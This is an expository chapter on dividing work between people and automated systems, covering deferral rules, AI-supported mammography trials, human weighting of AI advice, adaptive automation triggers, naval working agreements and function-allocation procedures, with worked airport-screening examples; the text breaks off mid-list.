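The main analysis covered aircraft for which the computer's cues split two against two, so the computer could only guess. The table shows how often the final answer followed the fifth cue; following it was the best available strategy in those cases.

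| Workload | Manual | Override | Screening | Computer alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 aircraft on screen | 74.6% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 50.0% |
| 15 aircraft on screen | 61.3% | 64.5% | 70.9% | 50.0% |

With few aircraft, how the work was divided made no significant difference to performance. With many, performance fell in the manual and override conditions but held steady with screening, which directed people's attention to the cases where they could help most. Screening was clearly better than manual work (*p* = .005), but its advantage over the override condition was less certain (*p* = .074).

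The same experiment shows why a rule for deferral needs data on real people. The participants did not use the fifth cue perfectly, and their answers imply an accuracy of only about 61% on the tied cases. When the computer's cues split three to one, the majority was right 69% of the time, so unless the participants did much better on these cases than on the tied ones, it was better to leave them to the computer. A rule that assumed people simply followed the fifth cue would have deferred these cases too, because a person who did so would have been right 76% of the time.

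Training on past answers has its own weakness. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) object that work on dividing cases between people and machines, which they call "algorithmic triage", ignores how people's beliefs and effort change with the set of cases they receive. This work includes a 2020 paper by Mozannar and Sontag. A screener's record on all bags may be a poor guide to how the same screener will do on the deferred ones.

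### The operator's share of the cases

Deferral changes the base rate that the operator faces. If the invented machine only cleared the safest bags, the screener would review the other 6,118, and the share with a prohibited item would rise from 1% to 1.6%. If the machine also sent the most suspicious bags straight to a hand search, the share would fall to about one in 1,500. Since people tend to require more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, the screener might find fewer than 80% of the remaining prohibited items. The airport would have to measure the hit rate again and recalculate the limit.

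The deferred bags are also likely to be harder to screen. The machine has low confidence in its classification of them, often because objects overlap or have unusual shapes, which also makes the images hard for people to read. The average review may therefore take longer than before, in which case clearing 39% of the bags would save less than 39% of the screener's time.

Deferral removes easy cases that may help operators stay in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which describes AI in the German programme, reports that radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. This work is repetitive, but it may also teach them how much healthy breasts vary. The fault-diagnosis experiment gave weak evidence that people do not improve at a step they stop performing, though it did not test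 deferral.

An airport could reduce these problems by sending screeners a random sample of the bags that the machine would have cleared. This would let screeners keep seeing some ordinary bags. Hand-searching part of the sample would also help reveal the machine's misses, which would otherwise go unnoticed.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography tested a cautious way of dividing cases. The software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, but it never cleared a woman by itself. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard reading by two radiologists.

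*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with settings meant to place about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious places in the image. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start but were told to read the image before turning on the marks. They were also told to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

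| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, while screening found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. Workload was measured in readings rather than hours, and included those made at consensus meetings, which were about equally common in the two groups.

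An **interval cancer** is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers are the best available evidence of what screening missed. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so screening found 338 of about 420 cancers with AI and 262 of about 355 without.

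The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. Gommers and colleagues report that the rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The procedure therefore met its target, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), but these comparisons were only descriptive.

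Screening found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. It will take longer to establish whether finding them earlier saves lives.

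The trial does not show how much each part of the procedure contributed. One reader would probably miss more cancers than two, so the scores and marks seem to have more than made up for the lost reading. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists stricter with low-risk examinations and more lenient with high-risk ones, as the contingent criterion model recommends. The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-risk group, so they did not just follow the software. The trial took place in one region of Sweden, with one AI product and one brand of mammography machine, and the radiologists knew which procedure they were using.

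Other programmes have used AI differently. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, AI-assisted double reading in Denmark raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations and cut the reading workload by a third. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews the Swedish trial alongside a study that replaced one of two radiologists with AI and a Korean study that added AI to single reading. It advises against averaging the results because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

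The next step would be to clear the lowest-risk women without any reading, as the European certification of Vara's software allows. In the Swedish trial's interim analysis, a single radiologist found six cancers among 30,464 examinations with scores from 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. The true rate was higher if the radiologist missed any. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* reviews an earlier study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, which found that software could reduce the workload by 17% by excluding low-risk mammograms, but would also exclude 1% of those with cancer. In a population where six women in 1,000 have cancer, that is about one missed cancer for every 2,800 women cleared. The clearing rule could show whether this is acceptable, but someone would first have to decide how heavily to weigh a missed cancer.

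### Radiologist, machine or both

A hospital can also divide cases among a radiologist alone, the machine alone and a radiologist who sees the machine's output. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with or without an AI system's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI never received the clinical history. Because most chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

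The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their average performance. They did better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. The clinical history did help them, so they could use information that the AI lacked.

A simple model describes how people weigh the two sources. If *x* is the AI's probability and *s* is the person's own, then

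log odds of the final judgment = *b* × log odds of *x* + *c* × log odds of *s*.

If the two sources are independent and the prior odds are even, both weights should be 1. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky report that the radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own judgment a weight of 0.87. At the invented checkpoint, a flag should multiply the odds of a prohibited item by nine, but a screener who gave it a weight of 0.26 would multiply them by only about 1.8.

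Underweighting the AI's advice cannot by itself explain why the advice sometimes did harm, because a person who gives good advice too little weight still gains something from it. But the radiologists also showed correlation neglect, which can make a judgment worse.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would be best decided by a radiologist using AI. The conclusion therefore depends on how radiologists currently use AI, and better training could change it. The experiment also used an AI system first described in 2019, and a more accurate one would probably decide more cases alone.

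### Language models as first-pass classifiers

A general-purpose language model can sort cases without special training on the task. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this on fact-checking by having OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They asked the model "True or False?", took the probabilities it assigned to the two words, and calibrated them against statements with known answers.

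In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the model's probability, *x*, that the statement was true. The researchers used these judgments to estimate *V*(*x*), the share of statements people classified correctly at each value of *x*. The model alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, so it should decide alone wherever that probability exceeds *V*(*x*).

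At *x* = 0.5, where the model could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. When *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by copying the model. Unlike an ordinary confidence cut-off, these cut-offs depend on how well people perform. They are less flexible than a fully learned rule, which could also use the content of the statement to predict where people do well.

A second group of participants then tried several ways of dividing the work. "Confident cases" are those outside the cut-offs, which differed slightly when people could not see the model's probability.

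| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---:|
| People decide everything without the model | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the model's probability | 72.3% |
| Model decides everything | 73.3% |
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

The last two results did not differ significantly, so dividing the cases helped, but showing people the model's probability on the deferred ones added almost nothing. Deferral also cut the average human time per statement to 20 seconds, from 45 seconds when people decided every case and saw the probability.

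People underused the AI mainly because they were too sure of themselves. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. In the model above, participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own judgment a weight of 1.6, which is almost the reverse of the radiologists' problem. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to it.

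The statements GPT-4o was unsure about, and so deferred, were only slightly harder for people than the average statement. Participants who worked without the model were 1.6 percentage points less accurate on them than overall. This may not hold for X-ray images, where the person and the machine examine the same evidence, whereas in the fact-checking task people could search the web but GPT-4o could not.

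In August 2026, the researchers recalculated the best division for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. They combined its answers to 5,000 statements with the earlier measurements of people.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the model's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
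| Share of cases deferred to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, people would still receive about one case in seven, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Most of the deferred cases would be near the cut-offs, where people are barely better than the model. An organisation that has to pay its reviewers might reasonably defer no cases to them. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, which nobody has yet tested with new participants.

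Getting a usable probability from a language model can be difficult. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to state a probability in words or figures instead of reading it from the model's output, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5%, barely better than calling every statement true. Newer reasoning models do not readily provide the underlying probabilities, and the figures they state often seem to be rounded. Rounding makes little difference if the cut-offs are 0.33 and 0.69, but at the invented checkpoint, a model that rounded to the nearest per cent would give 0% both for a bag below the clearing limit and for one at 20 times that limit.

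### The cost of automating the remaining cases

The clearing rule treats the machine's accuracy as fixed, but an organisation can often pay for a more accurate machine. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for tasks that involve computer vision. It treats each task as a set of classification decisions with a required accuracy. The organisation chooses how accurate to make the AI, and people do the remaining work.

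Two relationships determine the best choice. First, accuracy becomes more expensive as it rises, because extra data, computing power and model size bring smaller and smaller gains. Second, a more accurate machine saves more labour because it leaves people with less uncertainty to resolve. Li and colleagues measure this uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

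At the invented checkpoint, the entropy is 0.081 bits per bag before the machine gives its yes-or-no answer and averages 0.056 bits afterwards. If the screener's time fell in proportion, the machine would save 31% of it. This example is only an illustration. Entropy does not distinguish between a missed bomb and a needless search, and a screener may have to search the whole image even when little uncertainty remains.

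Rising costs often make partial automation the cheapest option. Suppose an airport spends 1,000,000 units a year on screeners, and more accurate software would let it automate more of their work.

| Share automated | Labour saved | Yearly cost of software | Net saving for one airport | Net saving if ten airports share the cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 400,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 390,000 |
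| 60% | 600,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 580,000 |
| 80% | 800,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 750,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | −1,000,000 | 800,000 |

A single airport should automate 60% of the work, but if ten identical airports shared the software, each would save most by automating everything. The best division between people and machines can therefore change even if the machine's abilities stay the same.

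Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 vision tasks in 263 US occupations, using a survey of 3,778 people with relevant expertise to estimate the accuracy each task requires. They found it worthwhile for individual firms to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share rose sharply when many firms could use the same system.

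They argue that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run arrangement and not just a stage on the way to full automation. The fact-checking results call for caution, because a newer general-purpose model reduced the value of human review to almost nothing without any investment in that task. The argument is stronger where the required accuracy is extremely high. At the invented checkpoint, the machine can clear a bag alone only if the chance of a prohibited item is below one in 5,300, and automating the last bags to that standard may be very expensive.

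## Changing the level while the work goes on

A fixed division of work suits a steady flow of cases, but many operators have busy and quiet periods. The invented checkpoint might have three bags waiting at noon and thirty at 6 p.m. **Adaptive automation** changes its type or level during the work. It gives the operator more help in busy periods and less in quiet ones, because people also lose track of a situation when they have too little to do.

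### What triggers a change

Adaptive automation works as a feedback loop. The system measures something about the situation or the operator, changes the automation if a rule requires it, and measures again. At the checkpoint, software could count the bags in the queue. When more than 12 were waiting, the machine would start clearing the safest bags without review. Once the queue had shrunk, the screener would go back to examining every bag.

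*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes four kinds of trigger, which designers can combine. The checkpoint examples are invented.

| Trigger | Example at the checkpoint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | The police warn of an attack | Designers must foresee the event, and it says nothing about how the operator is coping |
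| Performance | The screener misses several projected weapons | Takes a long time to measure |
| Physiology | Heart rate or brain activity suggests overload | Hard to measure reliably outside the laboratory |
| Model of the operator | Software predicts workload from the number and difficulty of the bags | The prediction may not fit the individual |

Measuring performance takes especially long when targets are rare. A screener who takes six seconds per bag checks 400 bags in 40 minutes, and at a base rate of 1%, only about four of them contain prohibited items. Even then, nobody knows which of those items the screener missed. The airport would have to rely on projected weapons and show them often.

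Physiological measures can react faster, but they are ambiguous. De Greef and Arciszewski note that people often put in extra effort when a task gets harder, so the body may show strain while performance is still good.

A simple count of the work can be enough to decide when to change the level of autonomy. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo review a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and colleagues, in which military air traffic controllers had an aid that recommended descent paths. Pupil size and heart rate indicated a lower workload when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

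Automation also has to address what makes the work difficult. Taylor, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2013), in *What to Automate*, had 60 students steer a simulated ground robot while looking for enemies in a video and for changes on a map. About half heard a sound whenever the map changed, and the others had an autopilot. Switching the sound on only in demanding periods reduced workload compared with leaving it on, but switching the autopilot on only in those periods increased it. The students had too much to watch, and steering was the easy part of the work. Automating only the conveyor during a rush at a checkpoint might likewise help with the wrong task.

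### Who orders the change

The machine changes the level in an adaptive system, while the operator changes it in an **adaptable** one. Operators who choose when the level changes are less likely to be surprised by it, but they have to notice that they need help and ask for it, which adds work when they are already busy. De Greef and Arciszewski expect that an overloaded operator would often neglect to ask. A supervisor could make the request instead, but would probably need some measure of the operator's workload.

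As a compromise between the two, the machine can ask permission to change the level, or announce a change and make it unless the operator objects. These options correspond to levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, except that the decision is about the level of automation. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend starting with systems of this kind and allowing changes without permission only for specific safety responses.

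Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, compared suggested and mandatory changes in automation in a study at North Carolina State University. Forty people with no experience of the task did simulated air traffic control while also monitoring a gauge. The computer estimated their workload from their performance on the gauge and used this to determine when to automate part of the traffic task. One group had no automation. Each of the other groups had one stage automated: acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions or carrying out actions. In one trial the computer suggested each change, which took effect only if the person accepted it. In another the computer imposed the changes.

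During automated periods, people controlled traffic better when the computer had suggested the change than when it had imposed it, and better with automated information acquisition than with automated decision-making. Clamann had expected suggestions to work badly for analysis and decision-making, because considering a suggestion would interrupt demanding thought, but the results gave no sign that the best kind of authority depended on which stage was automated.

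That last result is weak evidence because 40 people divided evenly among five groups is only eight per group. The advantage of suggestions may be due to timing. People who can refuse a change will tend to accept it at convenient moments, so the automated periods in the two trials may not have been equally difficult.

### Dividing naval work by track and step

A crew can also set the limits of the machine's authority before the work starts. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft, 2009) proposes this for a warship's command centre, where the crew must identify the aircraft and vessels around the ship.

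Their design divides the work by track and by step. Each track needs several steps, including classification, identification, threat assessment and perhaps engagement with weapons. The machine's authority can differ for each step on each track. For example, it might identify an airliner that keeps to its lane, while an officer identifies a low, fast aircraft nearby. The system relieves the officer by giving the machine some steps on some tracks.

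The machine assesses every track, including those the officer is handling, and stores its assessments separately from the officer's. The levels of automation differ in how the system uses the machine's assessments. De Greef and Arciszewski define four levels, shown here for the identification step.

| Level | What the machine does with a track |
|---|---|
| ADVICE | Shows the identity it has worked out if the officer asks |
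| CONSENT | Also alerts the officer when their two identities differ |
| VETO | Applies its own identity, tells the officer and allows an intervention |
| SYSTEM | Applies its own identity and takes over responsibility for the step |

CONSENT gives the machine less authority than "management by consent" on the ten-level scale, because here the machine only points out a disagreement.

Before a mission, the crew makes **working agreements** that set the lowest and highest level the machine may use. A crew might allow anything from ADVICE to SYSTEM for identifying aircraft in civilian lanes, but nothing above CONSENT for engaging a target. The machine can then change levels within these limits without asking the crew, but it cannot take over a responsibility the crew meant to keep.

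### When the naval system steps in

De Greef and Arciszewski distinguish two reasons for shifting work to the machine. In **local aiding**, the machine handles a single track that the officer has overlooked or put off. Distance usually triggers this, for instance when a track is still unidentified at the range where it becomes a safety problem, or when a hostile missile gets close and nobody has engaged it. In **global aiding**, the officer is overloaded, so the machine takes over the work that matters least to the officer's grasp of the situation and gives it back when the load falls.

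Overload is harder to detect than distance. The proposed trigger combines signs that the officer is falling behind with an estimate of how much work the situation creates. The signs are slower responses to alerts and a growing number of differences between the officer's view and the machine's. The estimate depends on the number of tracks and on how many are unknown, suspect or hostile, since these need the most thought.

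Response time alone is a poor trigger, as an earlier test in *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (de Greef and Arciszewski, 2007) illustrates. The test used recorded data from one warfare officer, whose average response time was 32.9 seconds with a standard error of 3. The rule gave the machine more authority whenever a response took longer than 35.9 seconds, the average plus one standard error. In one scenario with 21 alerts, only two responses were within 3 seconds of the average, while seven were slower and twelve were faster.

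The band was so narrow because it used the standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average rather than variation among single responses. If the average came from 60 responses, a standard error of 3 seconds would imply a standard deviation of 3 × √60, or about 23 seconds. Ordinary variation would constantly trigger the rule, and collecting more data would narrow the band further.

Counting tracks seems more promising. In a simplified simulation, 18 students rated their workload higher with 19 tracks than with 9, and higher still with 34. The number of tracks behaving in a hostile way also rose, from 1 to 7 to 16, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more tracks from the effect of harder ones.

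Operators' ratings of their own workload can be misleading. De Greef and Arciszewski analysed runs without adaptation by four Dutch warfare officers and four assistants. Smuggling scenarios had more ambiguous tracks than conventional warfare scenarios, and they produced slower responses and a longer list of tracks awaiting identification, but the participants did not rate their workload any higher. They had apparently kept it comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of leaving distant tracks unidentified. One admitted that his ratings should have been at the maximum for much of the time because he had not finished the work, so a trigger based only on those ratings would have left him without help.

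De Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx (2010), in *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, evaluated the adaptive system with eight naval officers in a realistic command centre. They report an efficiency effect of 60% overall and 65% in the more complicated scenarios, with no negative side effects. This is encouraging because the participants were professionals doing work close to their own, but there were only eight of them, and greater efficiency does not necessarily mean more accurate identification. A comparison with a system that never adapts also cannot show whether the timing of the help mattered or whether the officers would have gained as much from more help all the time.

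### Fixed and adaptive target recognition

An experiment on whether the timing of help matters needs a condition in which people get the same help on a fixed schedule. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) included one. Sixteen young adults supervised a drone and a ground robot in simulated five-minute missions. They had to identify targets from the drone, get the robot past obstacles, answer radio calls and press a key when they noticed an icon on a map had moved.

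Four icons moved in the first half of each mission and four in the second. The missions differed in what happened at the halfway point:

- In the manual condition, people kept identifying the targets themselves.
- In the fixed condition, software took over target identification.
- In the adaptive condition, the software took over only if the person's detection of icon movements had fallen short of a 50% threshold.

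The table shows results from the second half, except for workload, which people rated after the mission.

| Measure | Manual | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation were clearly better than manual work on all three measures. Adaptive automation was also significantly better than fixed automation for noticing movements and for workload, but not for the questions. The paper gives the improvement in noticing movements as 54% in one place and 34% in another. Going from 42.9% to 57.8% is a relative gain of about 35%, which is close to the second figure.

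This gain is hard to explain by better timing. Each person did four adaptive missions, 64 in all, and the software took over in 60 of them, at the same point and doing the same job as in the fixed condition. Leaving out the people who had not needed help did not change the statistical results. The two conditions were therefore almost identical in practice, so something other than giving help only to those who needed it must have produced the difference, possibly chance. The experiment supports automating target identification when people have too much else to do, but it is weak evidence for making that automation adaptive.

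It also provides little information about classification. The researchers analysed the accuracy of target identification only for the first half of each mission, before the software took over. People noticed more on the map once they no longer had to identify targets, but the experiment did not test whether they would have caught the software's mistakes.

### The costs of switching

A change of level can surprise the operator. Billings and Woods warned in 1994 that adaptive systems may be hard to predict, and Taylor and colleagues note that changing the level can temporarily reduce performance. A screener who has not noticed that the machine has stopped sorting bags may not search the next few images carefully enough.

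Switching levels can also make it unclear who is responsible. Suppose a knife gets through a few seconds after the machine starts clearing bags. The screener may have assumed that the machine had taken over that bag, while the software still had it assigned to the screener. The airport could avoid such disputes by displaying on each image who decides, and recording it. Working agreements also help, but only if operators remember them.

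A system may also oscillate between levels, because the help removes the condition that triggered it. Suppose 11 bags a minute arrive at the checkpoint and the screener can examine 10, so the queue grows by one bag a minute. If the machine clears 39% of arriving bags whenever more than 12 are waiting, 6.7 a minute reach the screener and the queue shrinks by 3.3 a minute. The machine starts when the thirteenth bag joins the queue, stops about 18 seconds later when the queue is back to 12, and starts again after another minute.

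Separate limits for starting and stopping make switching less frequent. If the machine starts at 13 bags but continues until only three are left, it works for about three minutes and then stops for ten. Designers can also account for the effort of switching. Giele, Mioch and colleagues (2015) do this in *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams*, using a model that sets a robot's autonomy by weighing a person's workload against the coordination a new division of work would require.

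Having to approve each change adds the work of managing the automation to the operator's job. If an approval takes the screener three seconds, the two changes in each 78-second cycle take up about 8% of the screener's time. That is nearly as much as the 10% by which the screener was short of keeping up. With the separate limits, approvals take less than 1% of the screener's time.

A more predictable rule helps the screener but may also help a smuggler. Someone who knew that the machine cleared bags on its own only when the queue was long could choose to travel at a busy time.

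### A framework for describing the changes

Engineers, crews and lawyers need a common way to describe who does what before and after a change of level, and Van Tuijn and colleagues built their 2026 framework to provide one. They took NASA's eight levels for observing, orienting, deciding and acting, named each level, and specified whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. At level 4, "task delegation", the machine proposes a task and the person can choose another. At level 6, "goal delegation", the person sets goals and the machine chooses and carries out the tasks.

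The mixed design for naval boats uses different levels of autonomy at different steps. A further pattern describes how to switch the final step between level 4, where a boat waits for approval or the end of a visible countdown, and level 6, where it acts at once. The crew can configure these modes before a mission and lock critical tasks to level 4 so that nobody can make them autonomous during the mission.

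The labels leave some confusion about responsibility. The framework describes the human as "in the loop" at level 4, although the machine goes ahead if the operator does not respond in time. An operator who was busy elsewhere might not expect the machine's action to count as human-approved execution. Van Tuijn and colleagues themselves list confusion about who is in control as a disadvantage of the mixed design.

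The switching pattern bases the machine's authority on how critical an action is, not on a measurement of the operator's workload or performance, so a designer would still need to find a reliable trigger for switching. Nobody has yet tested whether crews perform better with the pattern, and van Tuijn and colleagues list its status as "concept".

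## Deciding which parts of the task the machine should take

An airport that buys screening software has to decide which steps the software should handle and how much authority it should have at each. Human factors researchers call this **function allocation** and have proposed rules for it since at least 1951.

### Two simple rules

The simplest rule is to automate everything that a machine can do at an acceptable price. It appeals to organisations that want to save on salaries, which *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes as the largest cost of systems that combine people and machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) objected that the rule leaves the operator with whatever designers found too difficult or expensive to automate, whether or not a person can do it well. At the invented checkpoint, screeners would get the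 bags with the densest contents and also have to monitor the machine.

Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, describes an automation conundrum in which the people overseeing a system become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over as designers add automation and make it more reliable. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, describes a version of this problem in cars. Early systems handle the frequent, simple hazards, and the driver remains responsible for the harder ones. If drivers lose the skill to handle these harder hazards faster than engineers can automate the handling of them, overall risk may rise even though every new feature works. Experiments lasting a few hours can't show how fast such skills fade over years, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

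The second rule is to give each function to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed the strengths of each in a 1951 report on air traffic control, and designers still call this the **Fitts list**. According to Sheridan's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people are better at recalling relevant information after a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, storing information briefly and then erasing it, and reasoning deductively.

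Such a list goes out of date. Fitts and his colleagues also said people were better than machines at perceiving patterns, but the machine at the invented checkpoint recognises prohibited items better than the screener does. The list also compares average performance, so it cannot be used to identify the bags that the weaker judge would classify better.

A deeper objection is that handing over a function changes the functions that remain. Bradshaw and colleagues use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over one step from a person and leave the other steps unchanged. If software takes over part of the visual search by drawing frames, the screener must also judge whether each frame is in the right place, and may search the rest of the image less carefully. Comparing the screener's search with the software's would not reveal either effect.

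When either people or machines are much better at a function, the Fitts list is still a reasonable first guess about which should do it. For example, designers can assign carrying the bags to a conveyor without running an experiment.

### The procedure of 2000

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed their four types and ten levels as part of a procedure for making these choices. It has five steps:

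1. Choose which of the four stages to automate.
2. Choose a provisional level of automation for each stage.
3. Examine the likely effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and change the levels if the effects are bad.
4. Examine how reliable the automation is and what its errors would cost, and change the levels again if necessary.
5. Repeat the process as the design develops.

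The result is a range of automation levels for each stage. The lower bound is the least automation that lets people do the job. For example, an airport that wants to inspect bags without opening them needs at least an X-ray machine. The upper bound is the most automation that the tests in steps 3 and 4 support.

The three researchers recommend different upper limits on automation for different stages. Designers can automate the acquisition and analysis of information to a high level if the system proves reliable. For risky decisions, the machine should at most suggest an option, and a person should carry it out. Risk here means the harm an error would cause multiplied by its probability.

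When designers automate risky decisions further anyway, the researchers advise keeping the automation of action at a moderate level, so that nothing happens until a person deliberately acts. This gives the operator a last chance to review the machine's choice. The protection is limited, because someone who presses the same button thousands of times a day may stop thinking about it.

The limit on decisions has two exceptions. The first is low-risk decisions, where a high level of automation is acceptable and asking the operator to approve every trivial choice could cause overload. The second is emergencies that leave a person too little time to respond. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and defensive weapons as examples of systems that must act at once, and adds that they need extensive testing and continued monitoring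 in use.

The stricter limit on decisions is consistent with the experiments in which wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information, though the evidence for a sharp boundary between information and recommendations is weaker. The numbered steps also make the procedure look more precise than it is. It gives no numerical threshold for "reliable" and no rule for choosing between a design that reduces workload and one that preserves situation awareness, so two careful teams could follow it and reach different allocations.

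### An allocation for the checkpoint

Suppose the airport uses the clearing rule's costs, which are 1 for a screener's review, 5 for a needless hand search and 10,000 for a missed item. It can then go through the stages in order.

For acquisition, the software should frame suspicious shapes but leave the whole image visible. The upper bound would allow filtering if the software were reliable enough, but this software misses too many prohibited items. Frames in the wrong place can also cause screeners to miss items, so the airport should use projected images of weapons to measure how often screeners find items outside the frames.

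For analysis, the software can estimate the probability that each bag holds a prohibited item, using data from this checkpoint rather than from a laboratory where targets are common. Designers can decide separately when to display the estimate. A screener who reads "0.1%" before looking may search less carefully, so the software could wait for the screener's own answer and show the estimate only if the two conflict, as the naval system does at its CONSENT level.

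The decision stage needs two levels of autonomy because wrongly stopping a bag does far less harm than wrongly clearing one. The low-risk exception therefore lets the machine send bags to the search table by itself, but only the screener can clear a bag.

The table compares this arrangement with three others for 10,000 bags. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the machine and the screener make independent errors and that hand searches find every prohibited item. In the second row, the screener sees the machine's label and resolves disagreements no better than chance, which is roughly how people performed in Boskemper and colleagues' baggage experiments.

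| Arrangement | Images reviewed | Missed items | Needless searches | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Screener alone | 10,000 | 20 | 990 | 214,950 |
| Machine suggests, screener decides | 10,000 | 15 | 990 | 164,950 |
| Machine alone | 0 | 10 | 990 | 104,950 |
| Machine stops bags, screener judges the rest | 8,920 | 2 | 1,881 | 38,325 |

The last arrangement costs the least by far, but the figure of two misses is optimistic because the items left for the screener would be rarer and probably harder to find. Having the screener judge the remaining bags still costs less than relying on the machine alone if the screener finds at least two of the ten items the machine missed.

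The arrangement nearly doubles the number of needless searches. An airport without enough search tables would have to let screeners dismiss some of the machine's alarms, and would lose some of the benefit.

In the action stage, the conveyor can move every bag, but it should hold each unflagged bag until the screener presses "clear". The emergency exception isn't justified here, because clearing a bag can be delayed.

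| Step | Machine's part | Person's part | Reason to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Takes the image and frames suspicious shapes | Searches the whole image | Screeners miss more weapons outside the frames |
| Analysis | Estimates the probability for each bag | Judges first, then sees any conflicting estimate | Search results do not match the estimates |
| Decision to stop | Stops every bag it flags | Can stop further bags | Search tables cannot keep up |
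| Decision to clear | None | Decides | Strong evidence that some bags are safe enough |
| Action | Diverts flagged bags at once and holds the others | Presses "clear" to release a bag | Screeners press the button without looking |

The allocation gives the machine less autonomy in clearing bags than the upper bound allows. The machine does not suggest "clear", because that label would be right for 99.9% of unflagged bags and screeners would have a strong reason to accept it without looking.

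On a later pass, the airport might apply the clearing rule and let the machine clear the safest bags on its own, because the low-risk exception also covers serious errors that are unlikely enough.

### A delegation matrix for office work

Managers who delegate work to AI systems now face the same choice. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes a Human–AI Integration Framework for project teams, particularly in software development. It rates each task on four inputs:

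- how clearly the team can define the inputs, the constraints and the expected output
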